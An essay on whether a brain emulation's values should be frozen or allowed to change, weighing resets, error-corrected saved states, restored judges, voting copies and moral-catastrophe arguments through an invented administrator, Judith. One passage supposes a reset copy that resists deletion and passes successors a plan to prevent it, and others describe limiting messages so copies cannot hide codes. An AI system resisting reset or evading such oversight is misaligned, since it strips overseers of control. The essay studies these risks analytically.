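# Freezing an emulated mind's values or letting them change: the costs of each and the options between

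## What would it mean to freeze an emulation's values, or to let them drift?

A whole brain emulation, or upload, is a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The plan is to scan a brain finely enough to recover its wiring and the properties of its cells, then run the resulting model on a computer, with a simulated or robotic body to provide sights and sounds. If the plan worked, the program would remember what the person remembered and care about what the person cared about. No human emulation exists, so claims about how an emulation's values would behave rest on argument, simple models and studies of living people.

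"Values" here means what an agent cares about for its own sake, as distinct from its beliefs about how to get it. Someone who takes the train to see her sister values her sister and believes the train will get her there. Values change over a life, and "value drift" is a neutral name for any such change, whatever its cause. In a living person, drift is mostly slow and hard to steer, nobody can reverse it on demand, and death ends it. None of these limits need apply to software. An operator might keep an emulation's values for centuries exactly as they were on the day of the scan. If the same emulation were free to edit itself, its values might change more than any human's ever have.

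*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that behaves like the original because it carries out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. Similarly, a simulation could match a person's moral opinions on every familiar case but differ from hers on the first unfamiliar one.

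### The state of the technology

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for a small roundworm and for the fruit fly. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, presented a map of the male fly's whole central nervous system as the largest brain map to date. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of single synapses measures about 1 mm³, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A connectome is also not enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had the worm's for decades and still cannot emulate its brain activity, as the MIT doctoral student Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* In March 2026 Andregg (2026), the head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, described in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* a fly connectome, run with a very simple rule for each neuron,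 steering a simulated fly body. He conceded that this fly cannot form long-term memories. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* replied that the walking and grooming were routines already written into the body model, which the connectome only switched on. Another team then trained a *worm's* connectome to walk a fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported. The same article reported that Eon's own head of engineering conceded that his fly is not a full copy. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 survey, writes that he expects a human brain on a computer within a few decades, but not within a few years.

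### Saving, copying, speeding up, editing

Four properties would distinguish an emulation from the person it came from, and Shulman (2010) used all four in one economic argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*.

An operator could store an emulation's complete condition at one moment, called a *saved state*, and restart the emulation from it at any time. In the commercial use Shulman describes, the operator saves a worker at the hour when she is at her best and starts a fresh copy from that state for every short job. The worker never gets tired, but she also learns nothing from one job to the next, and she has the same values on her thousandth job as on her first.

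Every copy of an emulation starts with the values in its saved state. Shulman imagines billions of copies of one mind staffing an army, a civil service and a police force, all with the same outlook. But copies that keep running will have different experiences, and their values may diverge. He proposes deleting each copy after it has worked briefly and replacing it with a fresh one, which is called a *reset*.

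An emulation that runs a hundred times faster than a brain lives through a century while its friends outside live through a year, so any changes a century makes to its mind will have happened before they have had much time to notice. Such speed may well arrive last. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one emulation at ordinary human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 top-end H100-class AI processors, and concludes that the first emulations would be slow and expensive.

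Last, somebody could edit the emulation directly. Shulman suggests altering the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, which matters less to the experimenter if a healthy state has been saved. Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists changes to a mind's own motivational system among the ways it could improve itself. An emulation that deliberately edits its own mind is practicing *self-modification*, and after the first edit, it judges the second with an already altered mind.

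These properties can stabilise an emulation's values or destabilise them, depending on how an operator uses them. A saved state lets the operator keep a mind unchanged, but it also makes reckless editing more tempting, because the operator can undo a bad edit. An edit could remove a conscience as easily as a tendency to drift.

### Why anyone wants a human starting point

Much of the interest in emulations comes from people who worry about advanced AI. Nobody knows how to build a highly capable machine and be sure it has the goals its makers intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. An emulation seems to avoid this problem because the person's values are copied along with the brain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, call emulation a straightforward way to build a general AI that shares some of its creators' goals, and they think it would reproduce those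 goals in great detail.

They also name two problems. People's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person, each pursuing its own happiness, could end up fighting each other. People's values also drift, in ways that serve no purpose in a system meant to stay faithful to a goal. The second problem is the serious one here, because a human starting point is an advantage only while the emulation stays near it. Andregg promises an upload that is editable, faster than real time and aligned with its owner's values, but the editing and the speed put that alignment at risk.

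Schons says he took up brain emulation mainly to reduce the dangers of AI, but he is less certain of that case today because AI is moving so fast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* judges that emulations will very probably come too late to help. These doubts are about timing, and whether emulations arrived early or long after the first powerful AI systems, their values would still either stay fixed or change.

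### How values change

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list the usual causes of value change in humans: the state of the body, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Experience should be listed separately from information, and direct editing can also change an emulation's values.

Changes that come from new facts are the least worrying, because the underlying values often stay the same. A man who stops buying his cheap shirts after learning that they come from a sweatshop may care about the same things as before. An argument can change the values themselves, by persuading him that something he had never thought about matters in itself. Experience can do this without any argument, as when people come back from a war, or from a year of nursing a dying parent, with different priorities but no new belief they could write down.

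Social pressure affects most people most of the time, and for an emulation, much of it might come from its own copies. Nobody knows how a person would change after decades among colleagues who share all her assumptions, but the way committees of like-minded people behave is a reason for concern.

An emulation differs from a human most in its body. Hunger and age change what people care about, but a program gets hungry only if somebody writes hunger into it, and whoever makes that choice has some influence over its values. Values might also drift because of how the emulation learns. Most brain models today leave out the rules by which the brain rewires itself as it learns. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that an emulation whose learning rules were slightly wrong would probably stay coherent but slowly turn into somebody else, much as long-term drug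 use can alter a person's temperament. If so, an emulation could drift without anyone intending it, for a reason no human has ever had. The argument is an inference from how drugs and small genetic differences affect living people, and nobody has observed such drift in an emulation.

Direct edits can change values on purpose, or by accident when the editor is trying to do something else, for example improve memory or reduce anxiety.

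None of these routes is good or bad in itself. Social pressure has shamed people out of cruelty as well as into it, and a clever argument can lead a careful thinker to an appalling conclusion. *Corruption* is value drift for the worse, and *moral learning* is value change for the better through argument, evidence or experience. Both terms depend on a standard of better and worse, which anyone using them should state.

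### What a freeze can hold

*Freezing* means any arrangement meant to keep an emulation's values as they are at a chosen moment. There are at least three different things one might try to keep.

The crudest way to freeze an emulation's values is to freeze its whole mind. The operator runs only fresh copies of one saved state, and whatever a copy learns is lost when that copy ends. This preserves the values, but also everything else, including a picture of the world that becomes increasingly out of date.

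Ideally, one would freeze only an emulation's values and let the rest of the mind keep learning, but the values are hard to find. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a newly designed AI might keep its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, but that humans seem to spread theirs across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. An emulation would inherit that arrangement. An engineer who wanted to freeze someone's sense of fairness but not her knowledge of accountancy would not know which connections to freeze.

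The remaining option is to freeze authority, so that the emulation's values can change but its new values get no power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a version in which an institution stores a mind as a judge, starts it afresh when a hard case comes up, tells it the facts and follows its ruling. They acknowledge that if the world has changed a lot, the judge will have to learn a great deal before it can rule, and that this learning might also change its values.

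Freezing is something people do to an emulation, whereas *lock-in* is a condition of the world in which the values of those in power have become very unlikely ever to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global lock-in as a shift from a period when powerful actors might still end up with many different values to one when they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They are interested in cases that last millions of years or more. They define lock-in by likelihood because it is hard to say what an actor "can" change when it was built to dislike changing it. They admit that this definition groups a society that rashly fixed its first guess with one that thought for a very long time, stayed open to persuasion and simply became unlikely to change its mind. Freezing an emulation that keeps a bakery's books locks in nothing in this sense,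 but freezing one that runs a world government would come close to lock-in.

### Judith

Take an invented case. Judith is 45 and manages the budget of a regional hospital when technicians scan her brain and start her emulation. She is honest, fair to people she dislikes, and stubborn on behalf of patients who can't pay. She also gives no weight whatever to the suffering of animals. She knows that a pig in a crate feels pain; it just doesn't strike her as a reason to do anything. Suppose that this is a serious moral mistake. (A reader who doubts it can substitute what some kindly merchant of 1750 thought about slavery. The case needs an error that sits comfortably beside real decency and that its owner can't see.)

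If Judith's values are frozen at 45 and the freeze works, neither flattery nor a century of getting her own way will wear down her honesty. But her lack of concern for pigs will also last as long as the freeze does, and if the hospital's owners make ten thousand copies of her, all of those administrators will share it.

The alternative is to let her values change. After some years of arguing with a colleague, she may come to believe that all pain counts. Or she may spend those years among copies of herself who all agree with her, and conclude that the patients who complain are the real problem. She may also find it distressing to refuse people treatment, edit her mind to reduce the distress a little so that she can concentrate, and then find refusing easier than she should.

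Each of these later Judiths thinks she has improved. Judith at 45 might well object to all three, because a future self who takes money from sick people to spend it on the comfort of pigs looks to her like someone who has lost her way. This undermines a test for drift suggested by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in which a less-informed version of a mind hears an honest summary of what its more-informed version now wants. If the earlier version is confident that the later one has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken, that is one sign of drift. Judith's conversion could fail this test just as her hardening would. They acknowledge that their methods for preventing drift can suppress every kind of change, including change that comes from reflection and from learning more about the world.

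A policy for Judith's values can fail by blocking a good change, so that she never comes to care about the pigs, or by allowing a bad one, so that she stops caring about the patients. A perfect freeze blocks every change, good or bad, and full openness allows every change. The success of any policy in between depends on how well it distinguishes good changes from bad ones. If it does that poorly, tightening it prevents some bad changes only by blocking some good ones too. A blocked good change is easier to fix, as long as somebody can still unfreeze Judith, because the argument about the pigs can be put to her again later. A bad change is harder to fix because it may damage the judgment she would need to notice it.

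## How could an emulation's values be held fixed, and what would still change?

Suppose the hospital's owners like Judith as she is at 45 and want her to stay that way. They can't lock her values directly, but they can control how long each copy of her runs, where they keep the saved state, and who has the final say when a copy and the original disagree. Almost everything below about these methods is argument and arithmetic, because nobody has an emulation to try them on.

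### Resetting on a schedule

In Shulman's version of the reset, the operator first chooses a saved state and tests it. Copies go through psychological examinations and staged situations while the testers watch the software run. A state that passes becomes the template to which every reset returns. Shulman has in mind jobs that take less than an hour or so, and he expects the copies to consent to their deletion in advance. (Whether a reset kills someone is a question about what freezing costs.)

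The method relies on the fact that a person's values seldom change much in an hour, especially one spent on calm, routine work. Nobody knows how long the interval could safely be, and a week might be fine, but a shorter interval leaves less time for values to drift. It also makes testing easier because, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in *AGI and Lock-in*, the testers need to examine only short stretches of experience.

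Some jobs take years, however. A 2011 thought experiment tries to handle these by letting copies of an emulation build up a library of written text. An operator uploads a scientist with Gandhi's ethics and Einstein's ability, runs him at very high speed, and gives him the job of making the world safe. The operator resets him to his original state after each hour he experiences, so no copy is ever more than an hour older than the scientist was when he was scanned. Each copy can leave the next whatever he likes, but only as text. At a hundred times human speed, each hour would take 36 seconds of real time, and the chain of copies would put in the working hours of a forty-year career in about a month.

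The operator insists on text because memories would bring back the hour's moods and habits along with its results. Shulman restricts communication even further in a different case, where teams of emulations carry out inspections for countries that don't trust each other. He would regularly return the inspectors to their saved states and allow them only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in the messages.

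### Keeping the saved state intact

A reset reproduces any errors in the file it restores, and stored data decay. Stray radiation or worn hardware occasionally turns a 1 into a 0. The solution is to keep several copies of every bit and use the value that most of them share.

Suppose the saved state takes up a petabyte (a million gigabytes) and each stored bit has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on a given day, a plausible rate for ordinary computer memory. If the operator keeps three copies of each bit and once a day corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two, about two million bits would still go wrong over a billion years. With five copies, an error gets through only when at least three flip on the same day. The chance of even one wrong bit in the whole petabyte over a billion years falls to about 1 in 10,000.

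More efficient error-correcting codes exist. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite a theorem from information theory showing that, for long enough files, a fixed multiple of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as one likes. An emulation also needs protection from errors while it runs. The operator can split the computation into steps, run each step on several machines, and pass on the most common result. The hardware required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a computation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much hardware as one of a million steps to keep the same overall error rate. If the operator also stores the file at several distant sites, to guard against fires and earthquakes, and replaces any copy that is lost, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate act could destroy it.

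These results assume that errors occur independently. If a meteor hit the building, it would destroy every bit stored there at once, and no error-correcting code could recover them.

The more important limit is that error correction protects only the file and the correct running of the program. It doesn't prevent changes that come from experience, such as changing one's mind after reading a book. Judith's emulation could harden after ten years of refusing people treatment even if the computers ran the program without error.

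### Asking the original

The restored judge, a stored mind that an institution wakes to rule on hard cases, is meant for this problem. Waking it for every routine decision would be impractical, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that working copies keep running and learning for as long as their jobs require. These copies try to do whatever the fuller process of consulting the stored mind would recommend, and they ask when they don't know what that is.

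Copies that have changed less also supervise those that have changed more. A supervisor who has not spent ten years on the hospital's debts may not understand every decision made by a copy who has, but she can still stop a disastrous one. Unlike in a typical office, a copy has more authority the less it has experienced since the scan.

Using a central judge has two advantages over letting every copy consult her own sense of what Judith wanted. It is easier to check that a worker is trying to follow a ruling than to check that her entire outlook still matches the original's. And when a case is unclear, a single ruling stops the departments from drifting apart. The danger is that everything depends on the judge being right, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have several judges, who settle their differences before anybody acts on the result.

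A ruling might also depend on how someone presents the case. To reduce this, the institution starts many copies of the judge and briefs each one differently, by changing the order of the evidence or the summary. Some copies can advise on how to brief the others, and then they all discuss the case. If one argument keeps causing the copies to disagree, a sufficiently cautious institution can choose a mediocre but safe option and avoid showing that argument to any copy in future.

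### What a vote can remove

If the judges still disagree, they can vote. Suppose five copies of Judith rule on a case, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, where "wrong" means different from what Judith at 45 would decide if she had unlimited time. If they err independently, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five wrong votes. Voting cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.9%.

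Now suppose the copies all have the same bias, so whatever misleads one of them misleads all five. The majority is then wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single judge, and adding more copies doesn't help. In an intermediate case, suppose half of each judge's 10% risk comes from a cause that affects all five together and the rest comes from independent mistakes. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time, and adding more copies can't bring that below 5%.

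Copies of one person are likely to share many errors, because they have the same education and blind spots and find the same arguments persuasive. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend voting as a remedy for drift that is effectively random, with voters who have slightly different backgrounds. Giving the copies different briefings helps a little, but for their backgrounds to really differ, the operator must let them lead different lives for a while, which resets are meant to prevent.

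Whether the vote gives the right answer also depends on the standard used to judge it. If five copies of Judith vote on whether to count the suffering of pigs, all five will vote no. That answer is right if the standard is faithfulness to Judith's values at 45, but if she was making a moral mistake, the vote has preserved it.

### How notes carry a change past a reset

In a chain of reset copies with a library, each copy starts from the saved state, reads the library, and finishes its hour with values that depend on both. Then it adds something to the library. The reset restores the saved state but doesn't undo changes to the library.

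Suppose the hospital runs Judith this way. Copy 40 has a bad hour with patients who have lied about their incomes, and she writes that many hardship appeals are dishonest and need checking. Copy 41 is as fair as Judith was on the day of the scan, but she takes the note seriously because it comes from the colleague she has most reason to trust. She checks harder, finds more liars, and adds a stricter rule. By copy 400, the hospital refuses appeals by default. Every copy who shaped that policy began her hour with Judith's original values, and perhaps none of them changed much during it, but the hospital treats its patients as it would if one Judith had slowly hardened over all 400 hours.

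Notes can also pass on a real change in values, and they transmit moral learning as readily as corruption. An argument that converted one copy will probably convert the next, because the next copy starts with the same mind. If copy 40 comes to believe that animal pain matters and writes down why, her successors may all come to believe the same within ten minutes of starting work.

A copy might also decide that it doesn't want to be reset and leave its successors a plan for preventing it, with each successor adding a step. Shulman proposes choosing people who accept deletion, but this only determines a copy's attitude at the start of the hour, before it has read anything that could change its mind.

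The operator could censor the library by allowing only short public messages that outsiders read, which would make conspiracy harder. But a filter strict enough to remove everything that could influence a reader's values would also have to remove the reasons for decisions, and a successor with only instructions could not tell when they were out of date. Even if the operator deleted the whole library, copy 40 would still influence copy 41 through the budget she approved, the staff she hired and the letters she sent.

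### Work that needs a memory

Reading the library takes time, even if its contents are harmless. Suppose each copy works for an hour and leaves notes that take each later copy one minute to read. The second copy has 59 minutes for new work, the third has 58, and the sixty-first has none. The chain does about 30 hours of new work in total, however long the operator keeps it running. The copies can raise this limit by condensing the notes, but condensing also takes time, and whoever does it decides which findings and reasons to keep.

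Some people have tried working this way. In a game called relay programming, each member of a team works on a hard problem for ten minutes and then passes it to the next. One such problem asks for the smallest cube number for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. A programmer who proposed this problem thought he could probably solve it alone in five hours, or thirty turns. One player in a relay experiment compared it to returning to his own project after a break. He lost time whenever he had to work out something missing from the notes, especially what to do next. In 2018 the research organisation Ought began a short project, also called Relay, to see how people divide up problems when nobody imposes a method.

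This is weak evidence, and copies of one person would probably understand each other's notes better than different people do. But the player's comparison suggests that writing the notes oneself doesn't remove the difficulty.

For longer jobs, Shulman proposes that the operator let a copy learn what the job requires, save it again, and use this newer state as the template for the short tasks. If Judith needs three weeks to master a new insurance code, the hospital has to train her only once. However, the new template also contains any other changes she underwent in those three weeks. After thirty such updates, the template has more than a year and a half of experience that no reset will remove, and its values are fixed only between updates.

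In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Robin Hanson, an economist who has written a book about a society of emulations, argues that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The single copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. An operator who insists on one template therefore gives up skill and innovation, while one who allows a template for each trade has many minds to monitor. Hanson thinks that detecting and removing differences in their values could be expensive. He grants that all the workers in one line of work might be copies of a single, intensively trained emulation, who would agree with each other more easily than ordinary colleagues do, but he sees no reason to expect the same of much larger groups.

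### Old values in a new world

The restored judge doesn't need a long memory, but it does need to understand the case. Suppose the institution wakes Judith after two hundred years to rule on whether it must treat people who can't pay. Most of the patients are now emulations, and thousands of them are stored and not running, some with damaged files. Nothing she believed at 45 settles whether a damaged file is a patient, or whether leaving it in storage counts as refusing treatment.

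Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard this as an especially hard case. Most goals depend on other concepts to refer to the world, and if those concepts shift, it is unclear what happens to the goals. Judith will have to work out a new idea of what a patient is, and by then she will not be quite the same mind that the institution stored. Whoever briefs her about the new world also influences her. Briefing a thousand copies differently would cancel out some of that influence, but not if all the briefings come from one department.

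Values can also stay the same and still produce the wrong actions, because somebody reasons badly about how to serve them. A civilisation might, for example, lock in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and freedom from pain matter in themselves, and that more of them is always better. It fills its territory with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Then somebody argues for a new design that seems to yield twice the pleasure from the same resources. The design actually maximises something else, but the argument exploits a flaw in how everyone in the civilisation reasons, so they adopt it. If asked what they valued, they would still sincerely give the same answer as before.

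The civilisation might try to prevent this by fixing its goal as a particular design of hedonium instead of pleasure in general. But that design may be poor, and a bad argument could still mislead the civilisation about how to produce more of it. Having many people review each argument under varied conditions would catch individual reviewers' mistakes but miss any flaw they all share.

A more drastic defence is to stop thinking about such questions. Most minds would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do ethics. Technology and ethics probably couldn't be kept apart, because new technology raises philosophical questions. Before the hospital buys a faster way of running emulated patients, for example, someone has to decide whether a patient run that way would still be the same patient. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the more extreme option of halting technological progress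 as well, which would remove most of the need for minds to keep learning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a civilisation that stopped too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

### Do things that last keep their values?

One reason people think emulations could have fixed values is that emulations need never die. The philosopher William MacAskill holds that immortal software could let people preserve their values indefinitely. Hanson (2022), reviewing MacAskill's book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that immortality is far from enough. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can also go on more or less forever, he says, yet their values often change greatly, and individual people change their values within one lifetime. He adds that software is already immortal, and it changes and "consistently rots". He also doubts that an artificial mind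 would keep its values in a separate compartment where nothing else could disturb them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list conquest, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and revolt from within as reasons past governments failed to stay the same. They think future institutions could greatly weaken all of these. Their evidence on death is mixed. They report Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also Anders Sandberg's analysis, in which the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Sandberg's figure measures time in power rather than change in values, but it fits Hanson's claim that removing death would not bring much stability by itself.

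Hanson is right about immortality, but a reset does more than keep a mind alive. An operator could return Judith to exactly the same earlier state every hour. Nobody does this to a firm, which lasts while its founders leave and its customers change. Hanson's examples therefore provide little evidence about whether a regularly reset copy would drift.

They apply more to the operator. Somebody has to choose the template, approve the updates, edit the library, brief the judge and pay for the storage. If that somebody is an organisation of ordinary people, it will have the staff turnover and changing fashions that Hanson describes. In software rot, a program can stop working even though none of its bits have changed, because the systems around it have changed, and then somebody has to modify it. The hospital will sooner or later have the same reason to update Judith, and the people who update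 her may have different values by then.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find their arguments about preserving information and protecting a dominant institution from outside disruption solid. They are less certain that minds could be made to hold the intended goals and keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit that they have no arguments that identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely.

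These judgements are about what an institution could do if it made the effort, and they apply mainly to newly designed AI systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such systems to allow more control than emulations do. They suggest that an operator might modify an emulation to drift less, or compensate with strong institutional control. We should therefore be less confident about an unmodified Judith than they are about new AI systems. If the hospital modified her, it would first have to edit the values and habits it was trying to preserve, and then test the result as a new mind.

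## What does freezing cost?

The case of Judith assumed that her indifference to pigs was a serious mistake. Anyone who froze a real person's values would want to know how likely that person was to have made a mistake as serious. Asking them wouldn't help much, because they would probably have corrected any mistake they could point to. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that nearly everybody is likely to have made one.

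### Mistakes nobody has noticed

Williams calls a wrong catastrophic when it is serious (nearer to death or slavery than to insult), happens on a large scale, and is one for which many members of a society share responsibility. People who bought slave-grown goods, or merely failed to object to slavery, share responsibility for it. He gives two arguments that his own society (the present-day United States and the liberal West) is probably taking part in such a wrong without knowing it.

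One argument is an induction from history. Williams claims that people can do great wrong while sincerely believing they are doing right, and that almost every known society has done so. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. He adds that we are in much the same position, because we can see how far our values have come but not how far they still have to go. So we probably have serious blind spots too.

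The other argument does not depend on history. Suppose someone is 95% confident in each of fifteen independent claims, such as that the number of people in prison is not a moral catastrophe, or that world poverty is not one. Her confidence that all fifteen are true should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so she should think it more likely than not that at least one is false. Williams considers these figures conservative. The full list would be longer, and on many questions a society can go wrong in either direction, for instance by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. Such errors exclude each other, which raises the chance that the society has made at least one. If all fifteen errors excluded each other, that chance would be 75%.

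The result depends heavily on how confident one is in each claim and on whether the errors are independent. At 99% confidence in each claim, the chance of at least one error is only 14%, and the list would need 69 claims for that chance to pass one half. Errors may also cluster, because the same habits of judgment shaped all fifteen answers. In the extreme case, where the fifteen claims are all true or all false together, the chance of any error at 95% confidence is 5%.

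But 99% confidence is hard to defend on some of these questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. When asked whether it is permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, 48% said yes and about 45% said no. If the question has a correct answer, a large share of philosophers have got it wrong. The question also concerns many animals, since Williams puts the number of pigs slaughtered each year in the United States at a hundred million.

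We judge the Romans by our own values and then conclude that those values are unreliable, but this undermines the induction less than it seems to. If there is one correct answer about slavery, and societies have disagreed about it, then many societies were wrong whichever answer is correct.

A better objection is that, unlike the Romans, we have mass education, a free press and a long record of past mistakes to learn from. Williams points out that his parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, so if today's values are right, his generation is the first to find them obvious. Better ways of finding mistakes do make our values more likely to be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if we had only just corrected the last of our mistakes.

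Williams's estimate includes both mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. If an operator freezes Judith's whole mind, she keeps both kinds. If the operator could somehow freeze only her values, she could still correct mistakes about facts, for example by learning that a prison policy doesn't work or that some animal feels more than she had supposed. His estimate therefore applies fully to freezing a whole mind but only partly to freezing values alone.

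### A mind from 1800 and a mind from today

Suppose somebody had scanned an English magistrate in 1800, and his emulation sat as a judge today. The magistrate was honest in court and kind to his servants. He also owned a share in a Jamaican sugar estate that ran on slave labour, and he sent thieves to the gallows.

Accurate information would correct some of his opinions. If he defends slavery because he believes that Africans lack his capacities, evidence can correct him without changing his values. But if he also thinks that a gentleman's comfort matters more than a labourer's life, evidence could correct that view only by changing his values, which is what the freeze is meant to prevent.

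His operators could have scanned an abolitionist instead, since Britain had plenty of them by 1800. But careful selection removes only the faults that the selectors can recognise, and the operators would still have been choosing by the standards of 1800. The abolitionist they most admired might well have held views about the rights of wives that few people would defend now.

Legislators have tried to freeze laws, too. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. The states never ratified it. Congress had an understandable motive, since the amendment might have prevented a civil war. Williams thinks even slavery's supporters should have seen that they might be wrong, and that this was reason enough not to make the policy irrevocable.

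We can list the magistrate's errors because people kept arguing for two centuries after his scan. Nobody can yet make that list for a mind scanned today, and it might include something that hardly anyone has considered. Williams's example is that one hemisphere of each human brain might contain a second consciousness, which takes orders from the first and whose suffering nobody has tried to relieve. He offers this only as an illustration of a blind spot.

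### Progress, or only change?

If the magistrate could see us, he would probably think we had gone badly wrong. We call the change from his values to ours progress, but we are judging it by the values it produced. If values had changed in a different direction, the people who ended up with them would have called that progress too. So a mind with frozen values may miss nothing more than the next change in fashion.

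The strength of this argument depends partly on whether moral realism is true, meaning that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. Williams assumes it is and says he is writing mainly for fellow realists. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. Someone who rejects realism can't call the magistrate objectively mistaken, but she can still say he was mistaken by his own standards, because he prized fairness and believed falsehoods about the people he treated unfairly. So part of the case against freezing his values remains even without realism.

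Realists have a different difficulty. Williams's arguments support the claim that our values contain serious errors, but a freeze has a cost only if letting values change would tend to remove those errors. In a simple model, a mind answers fifteen moral questions and gets twelve right, and then some event reverses one of its answers at random. The event spoils a right answer four times out of five, so on average the mind gets worse. For change to do no harm on average, events must be at least four times as likely to reverse any given wrong answer as any given right one. The required ratio is higher for a mind whose values are better to begin with.

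Some past changes in values do look selective, because their causes were more likely to overturn a false view than a true one. The campaign against the slave trade, for example, relied on testimony from people who had escaped slavery, new information about conditions aboard the ships, and principles that many slave-owners already professed in church. Other changes have followed conquest, money or boredom, and there is no particular reason to expect those to overturn false views more often than true ones. Nobody has a reliable count of how much moral change was of each sort. Williams wants a society in which good ideas outcompete bad ones, and he fears that ours is not yet like that.

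How much moral learning a freeze prevents therefore depends on the life the emulation would otherwise have led. Judith loses a lot if she would have spent decades arguing with patients, critics and people from other countries, but she may lose very little if she would have spent them among her own copies.

### One day out of a life

The drawbacks described so far come from beliefs Judith held throughout her forties. A saved state also contains whatever was true of her on the day of the scan.

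Suppose Judith's mood on any given day moves the share of hardship appeals she grants by about five percentage points, up or down. In a living administrator, these shifts mostly cancel. If each day's mood is independent of the last, her average over a thousand days will be off by only about 0.16 points. A thousand fresh copies from one saved state all start with the same day's mood, so their average stays off by the full five points. If technicians scanned Judith in the week after a patient had lied to her, her copies would decide every appeal for the next century with that lie fresh in their memory.

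An operator can choose a better day, but will usually choose the one that is better for the operator. Shulman has peak productivity in mind. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that finds its emulation does bureaucratic work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. Such a worker would be pleasant and quick, but she might not be a good judge of people who are exhausted and frightened, and the productivity tests wouldn't show whether she was.

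Age is harder to correct for, because values frozen at any age will lack something. Frozen at 45, Judith has never been frail, yet she decides what care frail people get. A living Judith would probably revise some of those decisions at 80. But if she were frozen at 80 instead, she might have lost patience with the young. There is no obvious age at which a person's values are most her own, and in practice the date of the scan would depend largely on when the technology arrived.

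The emulation itself may also contain errors. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) examines the compromises that builders would have to make between accuracy and cost. In one example, a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain from microscope images, proofreading suggested that some connections between neurons were missing. In a human emulation, missing connections could erase or distort memories. Builders could reduce such errors by running the reconstruction software for longer, but each extra hour helps less than the one before. Running the emulation in time steps that are too large can also cause errors, such as neurons starting to fire together when they shouldn't.

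Linssen and Koene propose checking an emulation against its original with a large set of tests, covering memory, planning, language, movement and social understanding as well as the activity of the network. They consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient. An emulation of Judith might pass every memory test and still be slightly less moved by a stranger's distress than Judith was when she was scanned, and a freeze would preserve that difference. Error correction would preserve it too, because it only keeps the file identical to what the builders saved, whether or not that matched Judith.

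The timing of the save is also a problem. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body behind could change someone's personality, needs, desires and goals. They suggest testing right after the upload, before those changes complicate the comparison with the original person. If the operator also freezes Judith at that point, every copy wakes up bewildered, as she was in the first hours after the upload, and never gets used to its new existence. If the operator waits until she has settled down, the saved values will already have changed, and the tests can no longer separate the effects of a bad scan from those of an unfamiliar life.

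Linssen and Koene warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a level of detail could damage it. Frequent resets to the saved state would stop that damage from accumulating, but they would also restore any flaw already in that state. A person who loses some function after a stroke often finds ways around the loss, while a copy who restarts every hour never has time to.

The operator could repair the saved state when somebody finds a fault, but it would be hard to say what counts as a fault. The tests are meant to measure likeness to the original, so a dyslexic person's emulation ought to be dyslexic. Judith's indifference to pigs could be a trait to preserve, or it could be damage from the scan. Once the biological Judith has died, there may be nobody to compare the emulated Judith with, and whoever makes the repair will have to decide what she ought to value.

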